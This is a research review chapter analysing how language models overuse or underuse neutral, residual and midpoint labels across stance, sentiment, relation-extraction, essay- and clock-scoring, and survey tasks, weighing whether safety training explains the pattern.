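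Uncertainty between the two sides can have the same effect. A model may be 90% sure that a post takes a side but give each side 0.45 because the post could be sarcastic. If "neutral" meant only that the author has no stance, it would get 0.10. If the definition also includes ambiguous posts, "neutral" is a correct answer, but whether it counts as an error depends on whether the human coders followed the same definition.

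The study compares general-purpose models with Jev, a specialised decision model. GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5 confused "favor" with "against" far less often than Jev did, but their error rates involving "neutral" were much closer to Jev's. This suggests that better models have improved more at telling "favor" from "against" than at telling either from "neutral". The comparison does not show whether they use "neutral" too often or too rarely.

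When there are many named categories, a text can be ambiguous in more ways. Pramanik and colleagues studied the classification of Bengali comments into seven named topics and "Other", which the instructions prescribed for unclear cases. Human coders put 291 of the 500 comments in "Other", while Gemini put 390 there, ChatGPT 427 and Grok 441. The coders found 20 comments about technology, but these three models each found between two and four. This would be consistent with the models choosing "Other" when a comment might be about technology, the economy or education and no single topic stood out.

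Claude, by contrast, used "Other" only 169 times under the same instructions and assigned 191 comments to "National", twice as many as the human coders did. A model in doubt can thus choose either a residual category or a broad named one. Because every model received the same rule, the comparison cannot show how often the models would have chosen "Other" without it.

### Rogers and Zhang's three studies

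Developers train chat models to decline harmful requests and avoid offensive answers. Much of this safety training is preference training, in which the model learns which kind of answer to give from ratings of alternative answers. According to the safety-training hypothesis, a model taught to be cautious in its own statements also becomes cautious in its labels. This would require the caution to carry over to a different task, because labeling a post pro-Russian describes its author's position without endorsing it.

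Rogers and Zhang base their argument on three studies. For the first, they collected more than 14,000 posts about the Russia–Ukraine war from Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to X, dating from February 2022 to July 2023. They told GPT-3.5 to act as a "narratologist", summarise each post's narrative in at most 20 English words, and label its stance as pro-Russian, pro-Ukraine or neutral. The prompt illustrated the two partisan labels with slang, such as a word that merges "Ukraine" with "Nazi" and puns that mock the Russian army. It described neutral narratives in general terms, as factual updates and accounts of battlefield developments "without assigning blame". Rogers and Zhang then reviewed the results with subject experts and changed the labels they considered wrong, mostly from neutral to pro-Russian.

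The second study, by Leidinger and Rogers, measured how often seven open models refused to respond to unfinished questions that invite a stereotype, such as "why do older men". The questions covered more than 170 social groups. Of the four models relevant here, Llama 2 refused most often. Mistral 7B also refused most of the prompts, and Qwen 1.5 refused fewer than half. Falcon 7B refused much less often, and it often completed the stereotype and then added a disclaimer. A safety instruction in the prompt made Llama refuse more often, but it made Mistral and Qwen refuse less often.

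For the third study, Rogers and Zhang gave these four models the Weibo posts and the original prompt. All four labelled most posts neutral, whereas the experts had found most of them pro-Russian. Llama chose "neutral" most often, followed by Mistral, Qwen and Falcon, the same order as for refusals. But Rogers and Zhang stress that the differences in neutrality were small, much smaller than those in refusals.

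### Does safety training explain the result?

The matching order suggests a link between refusals and neutral labels, since four models would fall into the same order on both by chance only about once in 24 times. But the models also differ in developer, training data and probably command of Chinese, any of which could affect the labels. The researchers did not alter any model's training. They also measured caution using stereotypes about social groups, a different subject from a war.

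The small differences between the models are harder to explain if safety training was the main cause. Falcon completed offensive sentences that Llama refused, so it should have labelled far fewer posts neutral. The similar results from four such different models suggest a cause in what they shared, which was the posts, the prompt and the human labels.

The prompt is a plausible cause. A post that favours Russia but uses none of the listed slang matches neither partisan example, but it fits the description of "neutral" if it reports an event. Asking for a 20-word summary may add to this, since the summary can leave out the sarcasm or loaded term that revealed the post's stance. Rogers and Zhang tried several wordings but compared the four models using only the final one. Testing a second prompt that describes all three labels in equally general terms would show how much the result depends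 on the wording.

Some of the expert labels are also open to dispute. One post that the experts reclassified as pro-Russian was summarised by GPT-3.5 as Hungary's refusal to support sanctions on Russian nuclear energy. Another is about a man who left his wife and children for a Ukrainian refugee. Someone who knows the propaganda of the period may recognise both as stock pro-Russian stories, but a reader who sees only the summary could reasonably call the first one neutral. The experts were also correcting labels that the model had already assigned, which makes their labels a less independent standard than ones assigned without seeing the model's answers.

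The published examples include errors that caution does not explain. In one post, Russian forces capture a Ukrainian who had insulted the mother of a dead Russian soldier. Llama wrote that the forces captured the mother, and labelled the post neutral. Falcon summarised the event correctly but labelled it pro-Ukraine. The experts considered all five sample narratives pro-Russian, but the four models gave them 9 neutral labels, 8 pro-Russian and 3 pro-Ukraine. These examples suggest that misreading contributed to the disagreement, though five are too few to represent thousands of posts.

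### Models before and after tuning

A stronger test compares a base model, which has only learned to predict text, with the tuned version of the same model. Osman, Kutlu and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Whose Side Are You On?*, using posts by politicians from many countries. They asked each model to identify the stance of a post and then to support it, oppose it, remain neutral or answer "not sure". Neutral answers were more common in the tuned versions than in the base models, rising from 3.1% to 22.1% for Gemma 3, from 0% to 11.4% for Llama 3.1 and from 5.1% to 16.2% for Qwen 2.5. They suggest that developers may have encouraged political neutrality.

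This is the clearest evidence that tuning makes neutral answers more common, but it concerns the models' own opinions. A model can decline to take a position on a post and still label the post's stance correctly. The tuned versions had also been trained to follow instructions, which may explain the rise instead of safety training.

*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that base versions of Falcon 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 answered survey questions with a nearly even mix of liberal and conservative positions, while the tuned versions were about as consistent as strong partisans. The two results are compatible, although they seem opposed at first, because tuning could make a model decline more often and also make it more one-sided when it does answer. In Osman and colleagues' data, once neutral and "not sure" answers were left out, the tuned models' answers to differently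 worded questions agreed more often than the base models' answers did. The size of the increase varied. Agreement rose from 63.0% to 70.3% for Qwen, for example, but only from 67.8% to 68.2% for Gemma.

Reif and Schwartz provide the closest comparison for labelling itself, having run base and tuned versions of five models on the same tasks. Tuning raised accuracy and made it more even across labels, which counts against the idea that tuning generally worsens one-sided labelling. But the tuned models' average probabilities were often further from an even split, so these models were more confident about some labels than others. Reif and Schwartz report averages over all tasks and do not report "neutral" separately, so it could have become more common in some tasks without affecting the overall result.

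*Extreme Speech Classification in the Era of LLMs* (2025) tested preference training on sorting extreme speech into derogatory, exclusionary and dangerous categories. Llama 3.1 8B reached an average F1 score of 69.52 after ordinary training on labelled examples and 68.40 with direct preference optimisation, a common form of preference training. The technique brought no gain, but it was used to improve the labels rather than to make the model safer, and none of the three categories was neutral.

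None of these studies isolated the effect of safety training. A researcher could do that by training two copies of one base model identically except that only one gets the safety data, then having both label the same posts. Kotte varied the safety wording of the prompt, which is easier but doesn't change the model's training.

Differences between commercial models suggest that any effect of safety training depends on how the developer does it. Anthropic trains Claude to avoid harmful answers, but in the data of Pramanik and colleagues, Claude labelled 231 of the 500 Bengali comments as negative, while the human coders labelled 90 as negative. ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok each labelled fewer than 30 as negative. Claude also flagged 26 comments as hateful, more than twice as many as any of the other three models but fewer than the 46 the coders flagged.

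## Neutral, "none" and catch-all labels in text classification

Language models overuse neutral, "none" and catch-all labels in some classification tasks and underuse them in others. Overuse appears mainly in stance tasks, where a reader often has to infer the writer's position. In sentiment tasks, models more often err the other way and label neutral texts as positive or negative. The same model can make both errors, so its bias on one task doesn't reliably predict its bias on another.

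### Abortion tweets in Kotte's audit

Kotte tested three open models with 7 billion parameters each (Zephyr, Mistral and Qwen2.5) on six tasks from TweetEval, a public collection of labelled tweets. The tasks were hate speech, offensive language, stance on abortion, sentiment, emotion and irony. Kotte ran each model on each task with four prompts. The plain prompt presented the task as labelling text for a research dataset. The safety prompt described the model as an assistant committed to safety and fairness whose alignment with human values was under evaluation. The third prompt described the model as a deterministic classification function, and the fourth required brief reasoning before the label.

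In the stance task, the options were "against", "favor" and "none". Human coders had labelled 67.5% of the 280 tweets "against", 16.4% "favor" and 16.1% "none". All three models found far less opposition, whichever prompt they received:

| Prompt | Zephyr: "against" | Mistral: "against" | Qwen: "against" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 27.9% | 43.9% | 43.9% |
| Safety | 25.0% | 37.1% | 46.1% |
| Classification function | 28.2% | 38.2% | 47.1% |
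| Reasoning first | 29.6% | 53.9% | 40.7% |

The best result, from Mistral with reasoning, was 13.6 percentage points too low, and the same prompt made Qwen worse. The safety prompt lowered the figure for Zephyr and Mistral but raised it by six tweets for Qwen. If caution were the main cause of the errors, a prompt that stresses caution should have made all three models worse. The Qwen result is only weak evidence against the safety-training hypothesis, because the prompt doesn't change the model's training.

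Evenly distributed errors also shrink a large category, but they cannot explain these figures. Zephyr chose "against" less often than random guessing among the three labels would (33.3%). If Mistral and Qwen had erred at the same rate in every category and split their errors equally between the other two, they would have had to mislabel 46% of the tweets to bring "against" down to 43.9%. Their macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for the three labels) would then have been about 0.48. Mistral scored 0.65 and Qwen 0.55, so their errors must have fallen disproportionately on the opposing tweets.

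It is less certain which label gained. Kotte writes that the models shifted towards "none" but publishes only the shares for "against", so readers cannot check how the tweets missing from "against" were divided between "none" and "favor". The F1 scores do not settle this either, because Mistral could have reached its score even if the whole shortfall of 66 tweets had gone to "favor", which would not have been neutrality bias. The prompts also listed "none" without defining it.

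In either case, the models' answers shifted away from the true majority label. "None" was the rarest of the three reference labels, so if Kotte's description is right, the models defaulted to the residual category rather than the most common answer, as in Rogers and Zhang's Weibo study. Kotte limits the finding to this topic. TweetEval's stance tweets about feminism and atheism would be an obvious next test.

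### The same models on hate speech

Mistral and Qwen made the opposite error in detecting hate speech. Coders had labelled 43% of the 500 tweets as hateful. With the plain prompt, Mistral flagged 60.4% of the non-hateful tweets and missed 5.1% of the hateful ones, so it put the share of hateful tweets at 75.2%. For Qwen, the corresponding figures were 53.3%, 6.5% and 70.6%. "Non-hate" was both the residual category and the most common label, so defaulting to either would have led the models to report too little hate speech.

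The other prompts lowered these estimates, but none brought either model below 65%. With the plain prompt, Zephyr flagged 23.9% of the non-hateful tweets and missed 31.6% of the hateful ones, and these errors cancelled out in the total.

On offensive language, Zephyr missed 72.9% of the offensive tweets and flagged only 3.1% of the others. Kotte calls this "leniency bias" and the over-flagging by Mistral and Qwen "overcorrection", but their over-flagging was specific to hate speech. On offensive language, Mistral missed 31.2% of the offensive tweets and wrongly flagged 16.5% of the others, while Qwen missed 26.3% and wrongly flagged 18.1%.

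One possible reason is that the prompt did not define hate speech. A model that applied a broader definition than the coders did would produce many false alarms and few misses. Kotte suggests that differences in training after the initial text-prediction stage contributed, but notes that the three models also differ in their base models and data.

### "No relation" when the right option is missing

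In relation extraction, a model reads a sentence with two marked names and chooses the relation between them from a list, for example that a person works for a company. Aguda, Wilson and colleagues examined what happens when the list contains no suitable relation in *Conservative Bias in Large Language Models* (2025). They used sentences from REFinD, drawn from companies' financial reports, and TACRED, drawn from news and web text. They kept only sentences that coders had placed in the residual category, about 13,000 from REFinD and 84,500 from TACRED.

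GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 8B reasoned step by step and then chose a relation from a list or "no_relation". Mistral 7B did the same on a subset. Aguda and colleagues counted two outcomes. In a conservative answer, the model's reasoning includes a relation that fits but is not on the list, and the final answer is "no_relation" or the nearest listed option. In a hallucination, the final answer is a relation that is not on the list. In one example from the financial reports, "owner of" or "shareholder of" appears in the reasoning as a better choice, but the final answer is "no_relation".

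Their headline result is that conservative answers were twice as common as hallucinations. The individual results vary too much to support a single ratio:

| Model and dataset | Conservative answers | Hallucinations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, REFinD | 1.1–1.3% | 0.04–0.06% |
| GPT-4, TACRED | 7.1–8.0% | 13.9–15.5% |
| Llama 3.1, REFinD | 0.3–1.1% | 4.7–8.2% |
| Llama 3.1, TACRED | 4.0–10.8% | 2.6–9.6% |
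| Mistral, REFinD | 2.5–19.2% | 3.0–3.8% |
| Mistral, TACRED | 13.0–15.6% | 7.8–8.7% |

The ranges cover two temperature settings. The conservative rate was the higher of the two in seven of the 12 combinations of model, dataset and temperature. The two rates also have different denominators. According to the paper's formulas, the first is a share of cases where the model fell back on "no_relation", and the second is a share of all sentences.

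The study is more useful for showing how a safe label such as "no_relation" loses information. The label covers both pairs of names with no connection and pairs whose connection isn't on the list of relations. A researcher mapping company ownership who saved only the final labels would record an owner and a company as unconnected, even though the model had identified the connection in its reasoning.

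A second prompt allowed the models to propose their own relations. GPT-4 did so for 7–10% of the REFinD sentences, but its rate of conservative answers rose to 38–41%. It often named a relation in its reasoning but did not give it as its answer, although the prompt now allowed this. The conservative answers therefore seem more like a default than a result of limited options.

The withheld relations were not always reliable. At the lower temperature, GPT-4 rated 62% of those in REFinD as close in meaning to its own answer under the looser prompt, but only 11% of those in TACRED. Caution may therefore have been justified more often in TACRED's news and web text.

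The coders had placed every sentence in the residual category, so "no_relation" was the correct answer by their standard. The study therefore shows how a short list loses information, but it cannot show that models overuse "no_relation". Li and Fang's manifesto sample, by contrast, contained no sentences that belonged in the residual category. Measuring overuse requires a sample with both sentences that belong in that category and sentences that do not.

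### Do stronger models do the same?

The 2026 comparison *Can Decision Models Understand Stance?* includes both kinds of item and tests much stronger models. One of its two datasets is ZS-CSD, a collection of Weibo conversations. Ding, He and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Shot Conversational Stance Detection*, had coders label the stance of the last reply in each conversation towards a target such as "Parents should check their children's homework". GPT-5.6 confused "favor" with "against" in only 35 of the 2,584 test conversations and Claude Sonnet 5 in 101, compared with 373 for Jev, the specialised decision model. But GPT-5.6 made 620 errors involving "neutral" and Claude 609.

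The paper does not report the direction of these errors, but it can be calculated. For a single label, with "hits" meaning the items that the model labelled correctly and "errors" meaning misses and false alarms together:

F1 = 2 × hits ÷ (2 × hits + errors)

GPT-5.6 had an F1 of 0.587 on "neutral" and 620 errors, which gives 440 hits. Xiang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Not All or None*, report that coders labelled 36.07% of the same test set neutral, or 932 replies. GPT-5.6 therefore read 932 − 440 = 492 neutral replies as taking a side. The remaining 128 errors were replies that took a side and that it labelled neutral. The same calculation for all five models gives:

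| Model | Neutral replies read as taking a side | Replies taking a side read as neutral | Share labelled "neutral" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 492 (53%) | 128 (8%) | 22% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 391 (42%) | 218 (13%) | 29% |
| Jev | 426 (46%) | 276 (17%) | 30% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 366 (39%) | 345 (21%) | 35% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 190 (20%) | 613 (37%) | 52% |
| Human coders | – | – | 36% |

The two most accurate models thus underused "neutral". The prompt does not explain this, because it defined the label more broadly than the coders' rule did, to include even texts too ambiguous to classify.

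DeepSeek showed a clear neutrality bias, which reduced only its share of "favor" labels. By the same method, that share was 16%, compared with 35% for the coders, while its share of "against" was nearly right at 31%. Qwen3.8-Flash assigned almost the correct number of neutral labels but labelled 53% of the replies "against", compared with 29% for the coders. A model can therefore get the neutral total right and still badly distort the balance between the two sides.

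Smaller models also overused the neutral label on these conversations. Xiang and colleagues tested four Qwen models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, using a method that selects relevant earlier turns. Together, the models recognised 72% of the neutral replies but 12% of the favourable ones. The published scores imply that they labelled about 57% of the replies neutral. On English conversations from Reddit, five small models using the same method labelled about 52% of replies neutral, against a reference share of 50%, so small models do not always overuse the label.

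Models may misjudge which replies are neutral in the Weibo conversations because so many replies do not mention the target. When Xiang and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini judge relevance, it rated 57% of the utterances in ZS-CSD irrelevant to the target, compared with 30% in the Reddit data. Yet the coders decided that 64% of the final replies took a side. Many presumably did so by agreeing or disagreeing with an earlier remark. A model that cannot follow the exchange has little evidence of a stance and may default to "neutral". A stronger model can follow it but may infer positions that the coders did not see.

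The comparison between models is somewhat uneven, because GPT-5.6 labelled up to 100 conversations per request and Claude up to 25, while the other models received one at a time. All four general-purpose models ran with their reasoning modes off. The results also depend on the dataset. On VAST, the English dataset in the comparison, every model had its highest F1 on "neutral". The paper does not give the error counts needed to calculate the direction of the errors on VAST.

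Pietroń, Tomski and colleagues (2026), in *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification*, tested models up to GPT-5.2 on sentences about eight disputed topics, such as nuclear energy and school uniforms. Depending on the topic, 49% to 62% of the sampled sentences contained no argument. The most frequent error, especially for GPT-5.2 and a DeepSeek model, was to classify such sentences as arguments for or against. These models, like Mistral and Qwen on hate speech, therefore erred away from both the residual category and the most common one, since "no argument" was both.

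A high F1 score on "neutral" does not show that a model is biased towards that label. Ding and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 had an F1 of 0.54 on "neutral" and 0.28 on "favor", and suggested that bias from its initial training or safety training might steer it towards neutral answers. In the later comparison, Qwen3.8-Flash also had its highest F1 on "neutral", but it used the label slightly less often than the coders did.

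### Neutral texts read as positive or negative

In sentiment analysis, models often treat a word's usual associations as the writer's attitude. *To Labor is Not to Suffer* (Chen, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) calls this polarity association bias. In one example, GPT-3.5 labelled a remark expressing surprise that tomorrow is Monday as negative, because Monday begins the working week. It also labelled a headline about "courageous" Americans as positive.

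Chen and colleagues tested five models from 2023 and 2024 only on texts that coders had labelled neutral. These were 7,323 tweets and 12,748 comments from GoEmotions, a dataset labelled for emotions. The models misclassified 63–90% of the tweets and 72–91% of the comments as positive or negative. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest error rate on both. Small classifiers trained on labelled examples from the same datasets misclassified 27% of the tweets and 21% of the comments. Six prompt variants, which changed the wording and the order of the labels, made little difference.

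The direction of the errors depended on the texts. All five models leaned towards "negative" on the GoEmotions comments. On the tweets, GPT-3.5 leaned strongly towards "positive", labelling 64% of the neutral ones positive and 22% negative, while GPT-4 leaned slightly towards "negative".

Chen and colleagues counted words from 24 categories, such as family, work and money, to link the errors to vocabulary. Leisure words correlated with incorrect positive-sentiment labels from Gemma 2 (0.74), and work words with incorrect negative-sentiment labels from DeepSeek (0.77). These correlations probably overstate the effect of single words because they use average error rates for groups of similar texts, which removes much of the variation between individual texts. They also do not establish that the words caused the errors.

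The sample contained only neutral texts, so it could not show whether models label positive or negative texts neutral. Karakaş and Şimşek (2026) cover errors in both directions in *Do We Still Need Fine Tuning?*, which tests six language models on 1,274 Turkish shopping reviews. Coders had labelled 288 of the reviews (22.6%) neutral. Llama 3.1 8B labelled only 6.0% of all reviews neutral, and Magibu 11B, a model built for Turkish, labelled 3.5% neutral. Llama labelled 16% of the neutral reviews correctly and 70% of them positive. Qwen3 32B, the most accurate of the models that answered every item, labelled 31% of the neutral reviews correctly. BERTurk, a smaller Turkish model fine-tuned on reviews from the same collection, labelled 61% correctly.

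When Karakaş and Şimşek left out the neutral reviews, several of the language models came much closer to BERTurk's accuracy. Accuracy rose from 77.3% to 90.8% for Qwen and from 72.4% to 90.9% for Magibu, while BERTurk's rose from 83.7% to 90.4%. Llama reached 86.8%, still significantly below BERTurk. Qwen and Magibu could thus tell praise from complaint about as well as the trained BERTurk, but they had not learned where these coders drew the boundaries of "neutral".

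### Task features that go with each direction

Models tend to overuse a residual category when the text implies a position without stating it, as did the pro-Russian posts in the Weibo war study and the replies in ZS-CSD whose position depends on the remark they answer. Models can also overuse the category when the list has no suitable option, as in relation extraction, or when they are instructed to put unclear cases there, as with the Bengali comments that Pramanik and colleagues studied. Kotte did not analyse individual tweets, so it is unknown whether the abortion tweets that the models missed were also indirect.

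Models tend to underuse neutral and "none" labels on texts that contain strong or evaluative words but, according to the coders, take no position on the question asked. In one of the Reddit conversations, a user asks whether Tesla offers a simpler and less error-prone cruise control. The coders labelled the question "none", but the models that Xiang and colleagues tested labelled it "against", presumably because it implies that the current system makes errors. The wording of the task may also contribute, because a prompt that asks for the sentiment or hatefulness of a text directs attention to cues for those labels, and almost any text contains some. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* reports that models acting as judges also tend to take a side on questions that divide people.

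How well a model understands the material also affects the direction of the bias. On the same Weibo replies and with nearly the same definitions, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash used "neutral" too often and GPT-5.6 too rarely. But weaker models do not always choose the residual category when they have difficulty, as the small models in the Turkish study show. All of these patterns come from comparing studies that differ in language, prompt and model. A stronger test would change one feature at a time, for example by rewriting the same posts to state their position openly.

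### Where the reference labels are doubtful

Human coders are also more likely to disagree with one another, or with a reasonable reader, over "neutral" than over any other category. In the Turkish data, one review labelled neutral advises buyers to order a larger size because the item is tight, and calls the quality average. This is a mixed or middling opinion, closer to the midpoint of a scale than to the absence of sentiment. A model that applies "neutral" only to texts with no opinion would reasonably give this review a different label. Karakaş and Şimşek report no measure of agreement between the two annotators who labelled the reviews. They also removed very common Turkish words from the texts, possibly including the conjunctions that mark an opinion as mixed.

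Chen and colleagues use the low error rates of trained classifiers to estimate how much of the models' error comes from inconsistent labelling. But a classifier can have a low error rate even if the labels are wrong, because it learns its coders' habits. When the researchers applied the classifier trained on tweets to the GoEmotions comments, its error rate on neutral texts was 57%, compared with 21% for the one trained on GoEmotions. They interpret this as a bias from the model's initial training that fine-tuning did not remove. It could equally mean that the two groups of coders applied "neutral" differently. The GoEmotions labels are particularly uncertain because its coders chose among emotions rather than rating texts as positive or negative.

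Agreement was higher in ZS-CSD, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.83 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). But its "neutral" label covers both replies that take no side and replies that are irrelevant to the target, and some individual labels are debatable. In a conversation about disgust towards babies with a "super male" gene, one user replies that some people love their children whether or not they are healthy. The coders labelled this reply neutral. Ding and colleagues' own trained model labelled it "against", which they say reads too much into the reply. A reader could defend the model's answer, since the user seems to be responding to the disgust.

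When GPT-4 was given no list of relations to choose from, it named a relation in 77–82% of the relation-extraction sentences that coders had placed in the residual category. GPT-4 may have invented some of these relations, but others are probably real connections that the coders had no label for.

Some studies count a reply as neutral when it doesn't match any allowed label. *Are Stereotypes Leading LLMs' Zero-Shot Stance Detection?* (2025) asked models to answer only "FAVOR" or "AGAINST" for about 20,900 texts about American politicians, and recorded every other reply as "neutral". This category held 61.3% of Llama's replies, 21.7% of Mistral's and 0.04% of GPT's. These replies could include refusals, explanations and malformed answers, so the figures measure how often each model failed to follow the required format.

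## Midpoints on rating scales and in simulated survey answers

Researchers use rating scales with language models for two tasks. In one, the model scores an item, such as an essay or a drawing, that has a reference label, so researchers can count the errors and measure their direction. In the other, the model answers a questionnaire, either as itself or as an invented person. Opinions have no correct answer, so researchers compare the spread of many simulated answers with the spread of real ones. Models avoid the ends of the scale in some scoring tasks but not in others. Simulated survey answers vary less than people's, but they often cluster at one end of the scale instead of the middle.

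### GPT-5 and the clock drawings

The most detailed test of endpoint avoidance uses a dementia screening task. In the Clock Drawing Test, a patient draws a clock showing ten past eleven, and a clinician scores the drawing from 0 (not recognisable as a clock) to 5 (accurate). *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* used 597 drawings from a national study of older Americans, 100 for each score except 0, which had 97. GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet scored them using a one-line description of each score. For comparison, the researchers trained a vision model on other drawings from the same national study.

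On the usual measures, GPT-5 came close to the trained model. Its average error was 0.67 points, against 0.52, and 92% of its scores were within one point of the reference, against 91%. At the ends of the scale, however, most of its scores were wrong:

| Reference score | Drawings | Correct | One point off | Two or more points off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97 | 34 (35%) | 57 | 6 |
| 5 | 100 | 22 (22%) | 60 | 18 |

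The pattern was stronger in Gemini 2.5 Pro, which gave a 5 to only 3 of the 100 drawings that should have received one. GPT-5 showed the same pattern on drawings from a separate group of Thai patients.

GPT-5 also gave a 5 to 26 of the 100 drawings with a reference score of 4, about the same number as among the drawings with a reference score of 5. This suggests that it could not tell the two groups apart the way the clinicians did. The researchers conclude that it could award the top score but tended to withhold it, but a model that only withheld the top score would still give it to more drawings with a reference score of 5 than of 4. Endpoint avoidance is clearer at the low end of the scale. GPT-5 gave a 0 to 34 of the 97 drawings with a reference score of 0 and to only 2 of the 100 with a reference score of 1, so it could separate the two groups but applied a stricter standard for a 0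 than the clinicians did.

### Why inward errors need a comparison

A third of the drawings in this test had a reference score of 0 or 5, the ends of the scale, where any error must be towards the centre. Even a rater with no preference for the centre would therefore make many such errors. The trained vision model provides a baseline for how many to expect. Errors towards the centre made up 25.6% of its scores and 34.0% of GPT-5's, a difference of about 50 drawings.

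The researchers checked this difference with a two-proportion z-test, which divides the gap between two rates by the size of gap that chance alone would typically produce:

z = (p₁ − p₂) ÷ √(p × (1 − p) × 2 ÷ n)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, p is their average (0.298) and n is the number of drawings (597). The result is 3.16. Chance alone would produce a gap that large in fewer than two of every thousand tests.

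However, the test does not account for GPT-5 making more errors of every kind. The published figures for average error, squared error and scores within one point imply that GPT-5 gave the wrong score to about 57% of the drawings and the trained model to about 42%. So roughly 60% of each model's errors were inward. The z-test shows that GPT-5 made more inward errors, but not that a larger share of its errors were inward.

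The score totals are better evidence. The trained model used each score about as often as the clinicians did, while GPT-5 used 0 and 5 much less often and made up the difference mainly with 1 and 4 rather than the central scores, 2 and 3. This pattern is endpoint avoidance, not a preference for the midpoint, which a scale from 0 to 5 doesn't have.

Whether it does harm depends on how a clinic uses the scores. The researchers' screening rule treats any score of 3 or lower as a sign of impairment. Scoring a 0 as 1 or a 5 as 4 leaves the score on the same side of that cutoff, so the 117 most typical errors would not change any screening decisions, though they would affect a count of the most severe cases.

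### Scored examples and medical wording

The researchers tried two changes to the prompt. The first added 30 scored drawings, five for each level. GPT-5's accuracy on true fives rose from 22% to 52%, but its accuracy on true zeros rose only from 35% to 41%. The two ends of the scale may have had different problems, which would explain the difference. Examples can show where clinicians draw the line between a 4 and a 5, but they may do less to correct an overly strict standard for 0.

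The second change tested whether the medical setting made the model cautious, an idea related to the safety-training hypothesis. The new prompt removed the medical terms and addressed the model as an expert in image quality instead of neuropsychology. Accuracy on fives fell to 5%, accuracy on zeros stayed almost the same at 37%, and the average error grew to 0.82 points.

The result does not support the idea of medical caution, but the new prompt also told the model that the clock should show 11:10, which the original had left out. This confounds the comparison, because a model checking for that exact time might not give a 5 to a drawing with one slightly misplaced hand. The researchers suspect that preference training passed on a human dislike of extreme ratings, but they did not test this.

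### Clustered scores in essay grading

Models that grade essays also use a narrower range of scores than people do. In *Close in Order, Off in Scale* (Rangel and Davalos, 2026), 18 models with downloadable weights scored 1,000 essays by American school students from 1 to 6, with the official scoring guide in the prompt. Of the models' scores, 97% were 2, 3 or 4, compared with 85% of the human scores. The typical model's scores had 0.62 times the spread of the human scores. It matched the human score on only 3% of the essays that people had scored 5 or 6, and on 8% of those that people had scored 1.

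Kimi-K2.6's average score was within 0.01 points of the human average, but its scores were as compressed as those of the other models, so comparing averages would not reveal the compression.

The models gave an average of 4.00 to the essays that people had scored 6, and 2.15 to those that people had scored 1. These figures overstate the clustering, because any two raters who disagree about which essays are best will show a similar pattern. If a model's average score matches the human average, its expected score for an essay is roughly:

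average + correlation × relative spread × (human score − average)

The human average was 2.94, and the typical correlation between model and human scores was 0.53. A model that used the full human spread would therefore still average only about 4.6 on the essays that people scored 6, and about 1.9 on those they scored 1. If its spread were 0.62 of the human spread, these averages would be 3.9 and 2.3, close to the reported ones. Disagreement over quality accounts for about 1.4 of the two points that the best essays lost, and clustering for about 0.6. The relative spread of 0.62 is a better measure of clustering than the lost points, although a rater minimising squared error would also narrow its scores, to about 0.53 of the human spread.

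Essay length accounts for part of the disagreement. Human scores had a correlation of 0.73 with length, compared with 0.42 for the typical model's scores. The models therefore scored the shortest fifth of the essays about half a point higher than humans did, and the longest fifth 0.78 points lower. This pattern resembles a pull to the centre because the longest essays also tended to get the highest human scores, but it may instead reflect different criteria for a good essay. Rangel and Davalos point out that a model that gives less weight to length may be following the scoring guide more closely.

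### Separating compression from chance

Chance errors in the human scores can also make a model's scores look compressed. Suppose two essays are equally good, but a generous marker gives one a higher score. That essay is more likely to end up in the top group, and a model that judges both correctly will seem to mark it down. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) takes this problem into account in an audit of 12 models.

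On 977 Brazilian practice essays, scored from 0 to 1,000, the models averaged 62 points above the human score for the weakest fifth and 216 points below it for the strongest fifth. Each of these essays had only one human score, so Sunkavalli also tested the models on four sets of English essays with two human raters each. He sorted the essays by the first rater's score and compared the models with the second rater, whose chance errors had not affected the sorting. All 11 remaining models still compressed the scale on two of the sets. The effect was absent on the third set and reversed on the fourth, which consisted of long stories.

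Compression therefore occurs in some grading tasks, but researchers cannot assume it in a new one. The trained vision model partly protects the clock study from the same mistake, because chance errors in the clinicians' scores affect both models.

Scores can also cluster away from the centre. In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Dou and colleagues, 2025), DeepSeek-V3 gave a 5 to more than half of the chatbot answers it judged on a scale from 1 to 5, and GPT-4o and Mistral Small favoured 4. When the researchers added a sample answer to the prompt and labelled it with a score from 1 to 4, DeepSeek-V3 and two Qwen models tended to give other answers that score too. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* nevertheless lists the study among those in which models squeezed their scores towards the centre.

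### Questionnaires with and without a middle option

*Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, an early study of how models answer questionnaires as themselves, tested nine models from the Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 generation. The researchers took questions from surveys of Americans, changed the answer options and asked each version 50 times. Two of their tests, each with 126 pairs of questions, concern the midpoint.

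The first test compared scales with and without a middle option. When a survey drops the middle option, people tend to move to the mild answers next to it, such as "increased somewhat". The chat versions of Llama 2 did the same. Their share of mild answers rose by 20.1, 21.3 and 26.5 percentage points, depending on model size, while the base versions changed by 1.1, −3.5 and 12.2 points. The chat versions may have used the middle option more often, which would agree with Osman and colleagues' finding that tuning makes neutral answers more common. But the base versions may also have spread the displaced answers more evenly over the remaining options.

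The second test added "don't know" to a scale that already had a middle option. Given this choice, some people who would pick the middle because they have no opinion switch to "don't know". The models hardly did this. The largest fall in middle answers was 4.3 points, and for GPT-3.5 Turbo the middle option gained 11.9 points. The models may have rarely switched because their middle answers did not reflect a lack of opinion, or because models seldom choose an explicit option for uncertainty, as *Let's Think in Two Steps* found for models acting as judges.

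Changes that should not matter had effects of a similar size. Scrambling the letters inside words, which people can usually still read, shifted the models' answers to these questions by as much as 15.8 points. GPT-3.5 Turbo's odd result may therefore be weak evidence of how it treats the midpoint.

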